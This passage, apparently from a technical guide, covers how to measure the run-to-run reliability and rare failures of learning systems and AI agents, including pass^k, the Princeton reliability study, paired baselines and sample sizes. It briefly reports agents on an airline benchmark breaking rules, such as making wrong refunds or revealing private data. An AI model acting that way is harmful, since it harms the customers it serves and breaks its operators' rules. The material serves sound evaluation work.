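The two results are compatible, because the confidence interval for the first five seeds, −0.080 to +0.147, includes the second five's mean of −0.056. The runs differed so much that five could not establish whether the new signal helped or hurt. For all ten seeds, Zou and colleagues report a mean of −0.030, with an interval that includes zero. A plain average of the two five-seed means would be −0.011. The reported mean is closer to the average obtained with another re-test of the first five seeds, in which the new networks played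 directly against their baselines and finished 0.006 behind on average.

The re-tests also help separate real differences between the networks from noise in the matches. Seed 1 stayed well ahead of its baseline and seed 3 well behind, so those networks really differed in strength. Seed 4's gain of 0.155 disappeared, so most of it must have come from luck in the original 200 pairs. Part of that luck was to be expected, because the researchers had used those matches to choose which stage of each training run to keep, which favors stages that happened to do well in them.

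In a final test on 1,000 new pairs, the network from seed 1 won 57.2% of its matches against its baseline, with a confidence interval well above 50%. If Zou and colleagues had reported only this network, their result would have been precise and correct for that run but misleading about the method.

Zou and colleagues also looked for differences between the good and bad runs, including in the accuracy of the win estimates, the size of the added signal and the way the networks ranked possible moves, but none explained the pattern. Longer training did not produce a lasting leader, because the lead changed repeatedly. In self-play a network learns from matches it produced earlier, so small early differences could grow, but they did not identify a mechanism.

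### Repeated attempts by a finished agent

To describe how much a finished agent varies between attempts at the same task, researchers use two measures that look alike. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

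For an agent with a 90% success rate and eight attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%, while pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Pass@8 is relevant for someone who can check the results and keep a good one, such as a programmer who runs each attempt through tests. Pass^8 is relevant when every attempt has consequences, as when an agent handles the same kind of refund for eight customers.

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. In practice some tasks may succeed every time and others never, and the same average then gives different results:

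| How the 90% success rate arises | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | almost 100% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | almost 100% | 58% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

An agent that fails the same tasks on every run is much easier to work with than one whose failures vary between runs, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else. The two agents can have the same average success rate, so telling them apart requires more than one attempt at each task.

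### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest measurements of this kind come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 14 models in the February 2026 preprint and 15 in the final version, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests to an airline, such as changing or cancelling a booking. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the other 24.

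Each model attempted every task five times. Where the settings allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. Agents in ordinary use often run with the randomness on, so they may vary more than these tests suggest.

Rabanser and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability: consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with technical faults and reworded instructions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success), and safety (whether it breaks rules or does damage). Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. This comparison depends partly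 on the choice of scales, since the overall score averages several measures, some of which, such as robustness to technical faults, were already close to their maximum.

The part most relevant to differences between attempts is outcome consistency, and its formula in the preprint contained an error. Let p̂ be the share of successes in K attempts at a task, and s² the sample variance of the results, which divides by K − 1. The score for the task was

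1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

When each result is either a success or a failure, s² always equals p̂(1 − p̂) · K/(K − 1). With five attempts, the fraction is 5/4 for every task with mixed results. These tasks get a score of −0.25, which the program raised to 0. Tasks with five successes or five failures scored 1. The measure was therefore just a count of the tasks on which all attempts had the same result.

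Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website with updated results, explains that the researchers replaced the formula with (2p̂ − 1)² after readers pointed out the mistake.

| Successes in five attempts | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Scores from before and after the correction are not comparable, but the old ones are still useful as the share of tasks on which every attempt had the same result. An older tracker page, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives 0.538, or 14 of 26 tasks. That model succeeded on 67.7% of its attempts but had mixed results on the other 12 tasks. *New Paper*, the post that announced the preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75% across models.

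The corrected score still depends on the number of attempts, K. Its expected value is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the agent's true success rate on the task. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but on average it scores 0.2 with five attempts and 0.33 with three, because a few attempts often agree by chance.

The tracker's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% and 0.795 for an earlier model. These percentages fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, not five, because 62 successes in 78 attempts make 79.5%, while no whole number of successes in 130 attempts does. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six. Accuracy therefore rose by 19 points while the number of inconsistent tasks fell by one. This agrees with the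 general finding of Rabanser and colleagues, but a difference of one task could easily be chance.

GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA, where Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model gives it an overall consistency of 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. The overall figure also covers how similar the agent's steps and costs are from one attempt to the next. According to the tracker, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. The newest model in the tracker, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover later models. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers during the test, so the stricter test may explain part of any change from earlier GAIA scores.

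Consistency is informative only alongside the success rate, because an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. On the tracker's page *Consistency on GAIA*, the three highest-ranked agents solve 20% to 35% of the tasks. In the overall ranking, the least accurate agent succeeds on 17% of tasks and has a consistency of 0.72, the same as GPT-5.5's average over the two benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that the smaller models fail the hard tasks every time.

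A count of failures also doesn't measure how severe they were. On τ-bench, the researchers had another language model check each attempt for broken rules. It found that GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 5.1%, which would correspond to five and four of 78 attempts, respectively. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, but a single one, such as revealing a customer's private data, can do far more harm than many unfinished bookings.

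### Average and worst results on the same tasks

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a task where small mistakes can ruin the result. The agent must download trade records page by page from a simulated service, remove duplicates and summary rows, retry after errors, and submit the cleaned records. The seed determines the records and the faults, so the correct answer is always known. The score is 1 if the agent submits every correct record and nothing else, and 0 if it submits no correct record. Each model did 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five versions of the task.

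Two models had almost the same mean but very different bad runs:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Runs that scored at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |
| Average of the worst fifth of runs (CVaR) | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 produced nearly perfect results more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, but at least one GPT-5 run failed completely, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. The two models resemble Systems B and A from the example at the start, though their means are much closer. Claude Fable 5 had both the highest mean (0.974) and the best worst run (0.824), so a user did not have to accept a lower average to avoid bad runs.

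The comparison of worst runs depends on very little data. The ten runs in the worst fifth of GPT-5's results average 0.720, for a total of 7.2. At most two of the 50 runs can have scored zero, because with three zeros the other seven runs in the worst fifth would have to average more than the maximum of 1. Another 50 runs could easily contain no zeros or several. The average of the worst fifth is steadier because it uses ten runs.

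In one case Zhang and colleagues found out why runs differed. GPT-4o scored either 0 or 1 on the version with duplicate records, so they repeated it 30 times and got 14 successes and 16 failures. The agent tended to request page 0, an off-by-one error, and it succeeded in exactly the runs where it eventually tried a different page number. The failures looked random to a user, but they had a single cause that a developer could correct.

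The original version of this benchmark hid all such differences. The program around the model, or scaffold, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself, so the model had few decisions to make. Two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without any language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues gave these decisions to the models and scored the submitted records against the correct ones. On one version of the task, the scores of seven models that had submitted identical data under the old scaffold ranged from 0 to 1.

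Comparing models requires the version of the test in which the models make the decisions. Someone who will use a model with the scaffold should test the two together, and may welcome the near-identical scores if the scoring checks the records themselves. The original scoring did not check them, and gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987.

### Small samples and narrow tasks

These experiments can detect failures that happen in a sizeable share of runs, but they estimate the failure rate imprecisely. Three failures in ten independent runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They would usually miss much rarer failures. For example, the bandit algorithm that committed to the wrong option in one run out of 740 would have only about a 3% chance of doing so in a set of 24 runs. The measurements therefore neither confirm nor rule out the kind of heavy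 tails that bandit theory predicts.

The studies also cover a narrow range of systems and tasks. Sahu and Pandey separated the sources of variation for only one agent and three corrections. Zou and colleagues trained a network of about five million parameters, tiny compared with a language model, on one card game. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers one kind of data processing, and Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each of their two sets of tasks. Fara-7B learned reliably what Holo3 learned only in some runs, so a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

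The agents in the two benchmark studies did not learn from one task to the next, so a failed attempt had no effect on later ones. An adaptive agent does learn between tasks, so its complete runs can differ far more than one would predict from repeated attempts at single tasks, or less if it learns to correct its mistakes. The only way to find out is to repeat the whole run, from the first task to the last.

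## Choosing the runs, the baseline and the failure threshold

Before the first run, a tester has to decide what will change between runs, which system will be the baseline, and how large a loss will count as a failure. These decisions can make the same system's failure rate high or low.

### What should change between runs

Runs can differ in the system's random starting values, the data it learns from, its environment, the order of events, and small hardware effects such as rounding errors. A test should vary whatever will vary in use. If 1,000 hospitals will each train their own copy of a system on data from their own patients, every test run needs new starting values and data from new patients. If a company will train the system on one existing set of records, the records can stay the same while the starting values change. If the company has already trained the copy it will sell, that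 copy stays fixed and only the customers' environments vary.

A tester who wants to predict failures in use should also test with the model settings and hardware that users will have. Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness, but they did so to isolate other sources of variation.

Each source of variation needs its own random draw. Taking every run's data from one large batch can hide failures, as it may have done for Sahu and Pandey's computer-use agent. If one seed fixes both the starting values and the order of tasks, the test can still measure the total variation, but nobody can tell which of the two caused a bad run.

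Software can also run different tests from the ones the tester chose. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained programs to drive in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic. They requested test roads 10,000 to 10,049, but the software divided each number by 10,000 and used the remainder. It therefore tested the programs on roads 0 to 49 from the training pool, and the results do not show how the programs would drive on new roads.

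Many measurements from one run still count as one run, just as repeated trials of one trained system count as one system. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in a single run. All the packets share one network layout and one seed, so a standard error calculated with a sample size of one million would be far too small. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers. A failure rate likewise requires classifying each run once, as a failure or not.

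Test conditions can also change over time. If the baseline runs in the morning and the adaptive system in the afternoon, the effect of a busier server may be mistaken for a difference between the systems. Krishnamachari recommends running both systems in every environment, in random order.

### Which baseline to use

Someone deciding whether to replace a system needs a comparison with the system in use. A test of whether adaptation itself helps should use the adaptive system with learning switched off as the baseline, as in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose the system in use scores 50, a new model scores 65 without learning, and the same model scores 60 with learning. The adaptive system scores 10 points higher than the system in use but 5 lower than its own fixed version. The owner should switch to the new model and turn the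 learning off.

A third possible baseline is the best policy for each environment, which shows how much the system could have achieved. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) judge failures by the gap to the best reference policy under the same conditions, because a low raw score may only mean that the network was down.

Low regret against the best fixed option does not guarantee a small loss against the system in use. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a learner that sees every option's loss after each round. Good methods keep its worst-case regret to about √T over T rounds, or 1,000 over a million rounds. The loss against a fixed baseline cannot exceed the regret, but it can also be of order √T. The paper therefore treats the loss against a trusted baseline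 as a separate requirement and aims to keep it nearly constant as T grows.

A weak baseline makes almost any system look safe, so Krishnamachari advises using the strongest reasonable alternative. Tetteh and Fleming's results show how much the choice can matter. They compared a standard method, which penalises collisions during training, with a new one that also rewards a program when images of its driving match descriptions of safe driving. They call a test drive a catastrophe if its safety cost, mostly from collisions, exceeds four times the allowed budget. On a simulated racetrack, 8.0% of the new method's drives were catastrophes. The standard method's rate was 2.5% with matching training settings and 18.3% with an older configuration that made fewer updates, so the new method was either 5.5 percentage points worse or 10.3 points better, depending on the baseline.

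Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from these figures. One baseline had two runs and the other had three, and none of the cars checked for progress completed a single stage of the track. A car that barely moves seldom crashes, so a safety test also has to measure whether the system does its job.

The baseline should also get the same resources as the method being tested. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet, first with an easy reward and then with one closer to the real goal. Their method used extra training steps to decide when to switch. Its best success score during training averaged 0.389, compared with 0.215 for a baseline that used the second reward throughout. When the baseline received an equivalent number of extra steps, its average rose to 0.339, which removed most of the difference in best scores.

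### Paired runs

Each adaptive run should be compared with a baseline run in the same environment, not with the baseline's average. Suppose a system fails if it scores more than 20% below the baseline. The baseline scores 30 in a hard environment and 80 in an easy one, for an average of 55, and the adaptive system scores 35 and 60. Comparing runs within each environment counts the 60 as a failure because it is 25% below the baseline's 80. Comparing them with the average would instead count the 35 as a failure, even though it is higher than the baseline's score in the hard environment.

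| | Hard environment | Easy environment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 80 |
| Adaptive system | 35 | 60 |
| Lowest passing score, from the baseline's average | 44 | 44 |
| Verdict | Failure | Pass |
| Lowest passing score, from the paired run | 24 | 64 |
| Verdict | Pass | Failure |

Judged against the average, the adaptive system fails in the hard environment, where it beat the baseline by 5 points, and passes in the easy one, where it scored 20 points, or 25%, below the baseline. The failure rate is one in two whether the system is judged against the average or against each environment's own baseline, so the rate alone would not reveal the mistake. A developer trying to fix the failure would work on the wrong environment.

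Pairing also removes variation that has nothing to do with the choice between the two systems. If their results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gain is

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

If adaptive and baseline scores each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.9, the gain has a standard deviation of 4.5. If the tester matched adaptive and baseline runs at random, the correlation would be zero and the gain's standard deviation would be 14.1. Suppose the gains are normally distributed around zero and a loss of more than 10 points is a failure. Then 1.3% of properly paired runs fail, compared with 24% of randomly matched ones. Most of the extra failures would come from comparing an adaptive run in a hard environment with a baseline run in an easy one.

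Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect of pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households. A program learned a tax policy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the policy's goal and the outcome measured. In one comparison, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma treated the same runs as independent, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few types of tax policy the program learned, and that adding basic income made only small changes within that type.

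Using the same seed does not always produce such a correlation. In Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive results, the two methods' catastrophe rates have a correlation of about −0.3 across the ten shared training seeds at the hardest level. With so few seeds, the true correlation may well be zero, in which case pairing would not affect the precision of the mean difference. If the true correlation is negative, pairing would reduce that precision.

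Some simulators also ignore the seed or apply it only in part. MetaDrive drew new traffic at each reset even when the road stayed the same, and it carried some of its state from one drive into the next. Tetteh and Fleming therefore fixed the test traffic and started a new simulator for every drive. Five drives repeated under these conditions gave identical results. They could not pair test drives in another simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, because the same seed did not reproduce the same starting position. Testers can check for such problems by running one finished system twice with the same seed. Giving the environment its own seed is also safer, because two programs that share one random sequence fall out of sync as soon as one makes an extra random choice.

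### Setting the threshold by the harm

The failure threshold should reflect the harm a loss would do. If each lost unit does the same harm everywhere, the threshold should be a difference, as in the example trial, where 50 fewer cures among 1,000 patients is equally bad at any hospital. A ratio is better if the harm depends on the size of the operation, since a monthly loss of $10,000 could close a small shop but hardly affect a large one. Ratios work badly when the baseline's score is close to zero. If the baseline completes 2% of its tasks, a 20% loss is only 0.4 percentage points. With negative scores, as in the MetaDrive tests, "20% below" has no clear meaning.

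A floor is a fixed level below which a result is unacceptable, such as the minimum service promised in a contract. In a very hard environment, every system may fall below it. To isolate the harm caused by switching from the baseline to the adaptive system, a tester can record a failure only when the adaptive run falls below the floor and its paired baseline run does not.

Krishnamachari describes a related margin for showing that a new method is about as good as an old one. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets the largest acceptable difference, based on a real requirement or a known level of noise. The researcher then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin. This tests the mean, so it does not replace a failure threshold for single runs. With enough runs, System B from the first section would easily pass as no worse than its baseline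 on average, even though one run in twenty loses 60 points.

Harms that differ in kind need more than one threshold. An airline can correct a wrong refund but cannot take back a passenger's private data once an agent has revealed it. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and use the worst violation in each task. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. They keep this score out of the overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a high average.

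The safety score can obscure the same difference. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. Reporting a separate failure rate for each severity level avoids having to decide how many wrong refunds are as bad as one leak.

### Why the threshold should not depend on the spread

Some testers define a failure as a result more than two standard deviations below the system's own mean. This threshold depends on the same variation that the test is meant to judge. System A has a mean gain of 5 points and a standard deviation of 1, so its threshold would be a gain of 3, and a run that beat the baseline by 2.9 points would count as a failure. System B's threshold would be a loss of 23 points, so a run that lost 22 would pass.

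The rule can make a system look safer as it gets worse. Suppose the share of System B's runs that lose 60 points rises from 5% to 25%. The mean gain falls from 8.4 to −6, and the standard deviation rises from 15.7 to 31.2. The threshold drops to a loss of 68.4 points, so a loss of 60 no longer counts as a failure, and the measured failure rate falls from 5% to zero.

### Bad endings and collapses

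A run can end badly because the system never learned the task or because it learned the task and then lost the ability. Wu and colleagues identify the second case with a collapse indicator that uses two thresholds. A run has collapsed if

best success ≥ τ_best and average of the last five evaluations ≤ τ_tail

The two thresholds depend on the task. With hypothetical values of 0.30 for τ_best and 0.05 for τ_tail, a run that peaks at 0.60 and ends around 0.02 counts as collapsed. A run that peaks at 0.03 and ends around 0.02 doesn't, because it never learned the task. A run that falls from 0.60 to 0.10 doesn't count either, even though it lost most of its performance. Drawdown, which Chan and colleagues use, would measure the size of that fall.

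Some runs of the robot-arm baseline never learned the task, and others learned it and then got much worse. The average success score was 0.215 at the peak and 0.022 at the end. Four of the eight runs never got above 0.03. Two others peaked at 0.60 and 0.69, but the eight final scores add up to about 0.18, so each of these two must have lost at least 70% of its peak score.

The remedy depends on whether a run collapsed or never learned. If the owner saves copies during training and tests them separately, a good copy from before a collapse may still be usable, but a run that never learned has no good copy. If the system serves people while it learns, however, a collapse does harm before anyone can restore an old copy. The indicator also doesn't use a baseline, so a tester still has to check whether a collapsed run ended far enough below its paired baseline run to count as a catastrophic failure.

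### Comparing the baseline with itself

Two runs of the same system in the same environment can differ by more than the failure threshold. To find out how often this happens, a tester can run the baseline twice in each environment, treat one run as if it came from the adaptive system, and count the failures.

Suppose the baseline's results in a given environment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 7.1, so one run falls more than 10 points below the other 7.9% of the time. An equally good and equally variable adaptive system would have the same failure rate. If the tester instead compares each run with the average of ten baseline runs in the same environment, the rate falls to 2.8%. Most of the remaining failures come from variation in the single run. This averaging avoids the error in the example with scores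 of 30 and 80 because all the runs come from one environment.

A tester should compare the adaptive system's failure rate with the rate at which noise alone crosses the threshold, not with zero. If the noise rate is high, the baseline needs more runs in each environment. Raising the threshold would also lower the noise rate, but it could exclude losses that do real harm.

Tetteh and Fleming accidentally ran a similar check on their new method instead of the baseline. They had planned a second set of MetaDrive runs to test a different calibration, but the software never applied it, so the second set repeated the original method. Each trained program completed 50 test drives.

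| Level | Catastrophe rate, original runs | Catastrophe rate, repetition | Change in points | Range across single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 runs) | 25.2% (5 runs) | −7.5 | 8–50% |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 runs) | 21.2% (5 runs) | −6.8 | 6–44% |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 runs) | 27.6% (5 runs) | +8.2 | 0–48% |

Chance would produce changes of this size. At the Hard level, single runs had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the difference between an average of ten runs and an average of five has a standard error of about 7. The results were not repeatable even with the same seeds. On the four seeds that both Hard sets shared, the rates differed by 11.5 points.

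This affects how far readers can rely on the study's main result. At the Hard level, the standard method had a catastrophe rate of 31.6%, 12.2 points above the new method's original 19.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points. With the new method's rate from the repetition, the improvement would have been only 4 points. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

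Comparisons between single pairs of runs are even less reliable. Suppose a Hard run counted as a failure when its catastrophe rate was more than 20 points above that of its paired run. If the rates were normally distributed and the paired runs were uncorrelated, a Hard run of the new method would count as a failure about 14% of the time even when paired with another run of the same method.

### Fixing the choices in advance

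A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. At MetaDrive's Medium level, the five runs of the standard method had catastrophe rates of 6%, 26%, 30%, 32% and 36%. The five runs of the new method had rates of 16%, 24%, 28%, 32% and 40%. The averages are 26% and 28%. Suppose a run fails if its catastrophe rate is above a certain limit:

| Limit | Failures, standard method | Failures, new method |
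|---|---|---|
| 29% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 34% | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 38% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The new method looks better with a failure threshold of 29%, equal with 34% and worse with 38%. Someone could pick any of these thresholds after seeing the results and defend the choice, and readers could not tell from the results when it was made.

Researchers can also change which method looks safer by choosing a different measure or measuring over a different period. At the Medium level, the new method had a slightly higher catastrophe rate but a lower average safety cost, 130 compared with 176. In the racetrack experiments, the matched baseline had a slightly lower safety cost than the new method in the last stage of training, 20.9 compared with 22.4. Averaged over the last ten stages, the baseline's cost was almost twice the new method's, 41.4 compared with 22.5.

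The plan also needs a rule for runs that crash or stop early. One racetrack run stopped before training ended and saved only its untrained starting version. Its group's average training cost is 37.6 without that run and 40.7 with the run's last recorded value included. If runs tend to stop because something has gone wrong, excluding them removes the failures the test is meant to count.

Krishnamachari recommends choosing one main measure and the test conditions before looking at any results, then reporting every condition, including those where the new method does not help. A tester can compare the baseline with itself before making these choices, because that comparison uses no results from the adaptive system. If the tester needs trial runs of the adaptive system to settle the details, those runs should not count towards the final result. Wu and colleagues used three seeds to choose when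 the robot arm's reward should change, fixed that choice, and then tested it on five other seeds. The average peak score on the new seeds was 0.394, so the choice also worked on runs that were not used to make it.

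## How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

A short test will usually miss a rare failure. System B from the first section fails in 5% of its runs, so a tester who runs it five times independently has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing only gains of 12 points and never the 60-point loss. The tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For the bandit algorithm that commits to the wrong option in one run out of 740, the tester needs about 2,200 runs for the same chance.

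### What a clean test rules out

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that n runs produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound after a clean test is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate p were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be less than 1 in 20. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

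| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Five clean runs are compatible with a system that fails almost half the time. For very rare failures, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without an accident to show that its car is good enough.

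The bound applies only to whatever the tester repeated. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave a language model 1,000 questions in Greek, and it never reasoned in Greek. This puts the rate of Greek reasoning below 0.3% for that trained model, but not for models from other training runs. The runs must also be independent. Sahu and Pandey's 24 runs all used subsets of one batch, so they count as only one run if the failure of concern is caused by a bad batch.

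### Estimating the spread from a few runs

The standard deviation is also hard to estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which determined some of the starting weights and the order of the training data. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

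Their 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. To derive it, let s be the standard deviation of the n results and σ the true one. If the results are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, this distribution has a simple form, in which the probability of a value above x is e^(−x/2). Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves the range from 0.0506 to 7.38. Here (n − 1)s² is 2 × 4.4², or 38.7, so σ lies between

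√(38.7/7.38) = 2.3  and  √(38.7/0.0506) = 27.7

The interval narrows quickly at first and then slowly. If more runs had given the same standard deviation of 4.4, the intervals would have been:

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 30 | 3.5 to 5.9 |

Rare failures violate the assumption that results are normally distributed. Suppose System B's good runs average 12 points with a standard deviation of 1. A five-run test would most likely contain only good runs, which would typically give an interval for the standard deviation of about 0.6 to 2.9 points. The true standard deviation, with failures included, is nearly 16. The interval is too low because good runs contain no information about the size or frequency of the bad ones. The clusters of results that Sahu and Pandey found cause the same kind of problem.

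Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their own results are not normally distributed either. Two runs scored near 76, while the third did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. They describe this as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%.

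Agreement between a few runs can be misleading. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained several algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. On average, the 95% confidence interval for the mean was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had happened to agree. They chose ten seeds for their main results. That may be enough to estimate a mean, but ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

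### Comparing means, comparing failure rates and meeting a limit

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the goal, which may be to compare two systems' means, compare their failure rates, or check whether one system's failure rate is below a limit.

For two means, the number of runs per system is about

n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)² · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference and σ the standard deviation of single runs. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value z₂ depends on the test's power, the chance that it detects the difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to training runs of language models with a standard deviation of 5 points. A gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per system, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Verma warns that σ must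 be the standard deviation between independent training runs, not the fluctuation of scores within one run or the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions.

Reducing σ can be more efficient than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7.

The number of runs the formula gives depends on the estimate of the standard deviation, σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need 11 seeds per system to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power. But their interval for σ ran from 2.3 to 27.7, and they would need 3 seeds per system at the low end and about 400 at the high end.

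For failure rates, each run counts as 1 or 0, and the variance of such a result is p(1 − p). With the same significance level and power, the formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 1% takes about 280 runs of each system, and 5% from 2% takes about 590. These estimates come from an approximate formula that becomes unreliable when only a handful of failures are expected.

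Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how many more runs a yes-or-no result requires than a score. The study trained two kinds of neural network, one with memory and one without, to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each, paired between the two networks. Detecting a 10-point difference in the success rate at the end of training takes 11 paired seeds. Detecting the same difference in the share of seeds that learned the task, defined as reaching at least 75% success in two consecutive checks, takes 93, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 369.

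Many of the 93 seeds were needed because the evaluations themselves were noisy. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks with new random choices, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. This noise accounted for an estimated 76% of the variance in the verdict, and evaluating each saved network three times would reduce the number of seeds needed to 46. Noise can also change which runs count as failures when many end close to the failure threshold. This matters less for a system like B, whose bad runs end 50 points beyond the threshold.

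More seeds also cannot make up for too few environments. Reveron-Fonseca's networks were tested on a fixed set of 64 maps. An interval of ±5 points for the difference in success takes 21 paired seeds for a claim about only those maps, but 178 for a claim about new maps. Testing on more maps would be better than adding seeds.

To show that one system's failure rate is below a limit, the tester fixes the number of runs and the number of failures allowed. The test passes if a system exactly at the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well:

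| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a limit of 5% | Runs needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester must choose the row in advance. Starting with 299 runs and adding more after each failure until the system passes the test would give a bad system several chances to pass. The same counts apply to tolerance intervals, which cover a stated share of runs.

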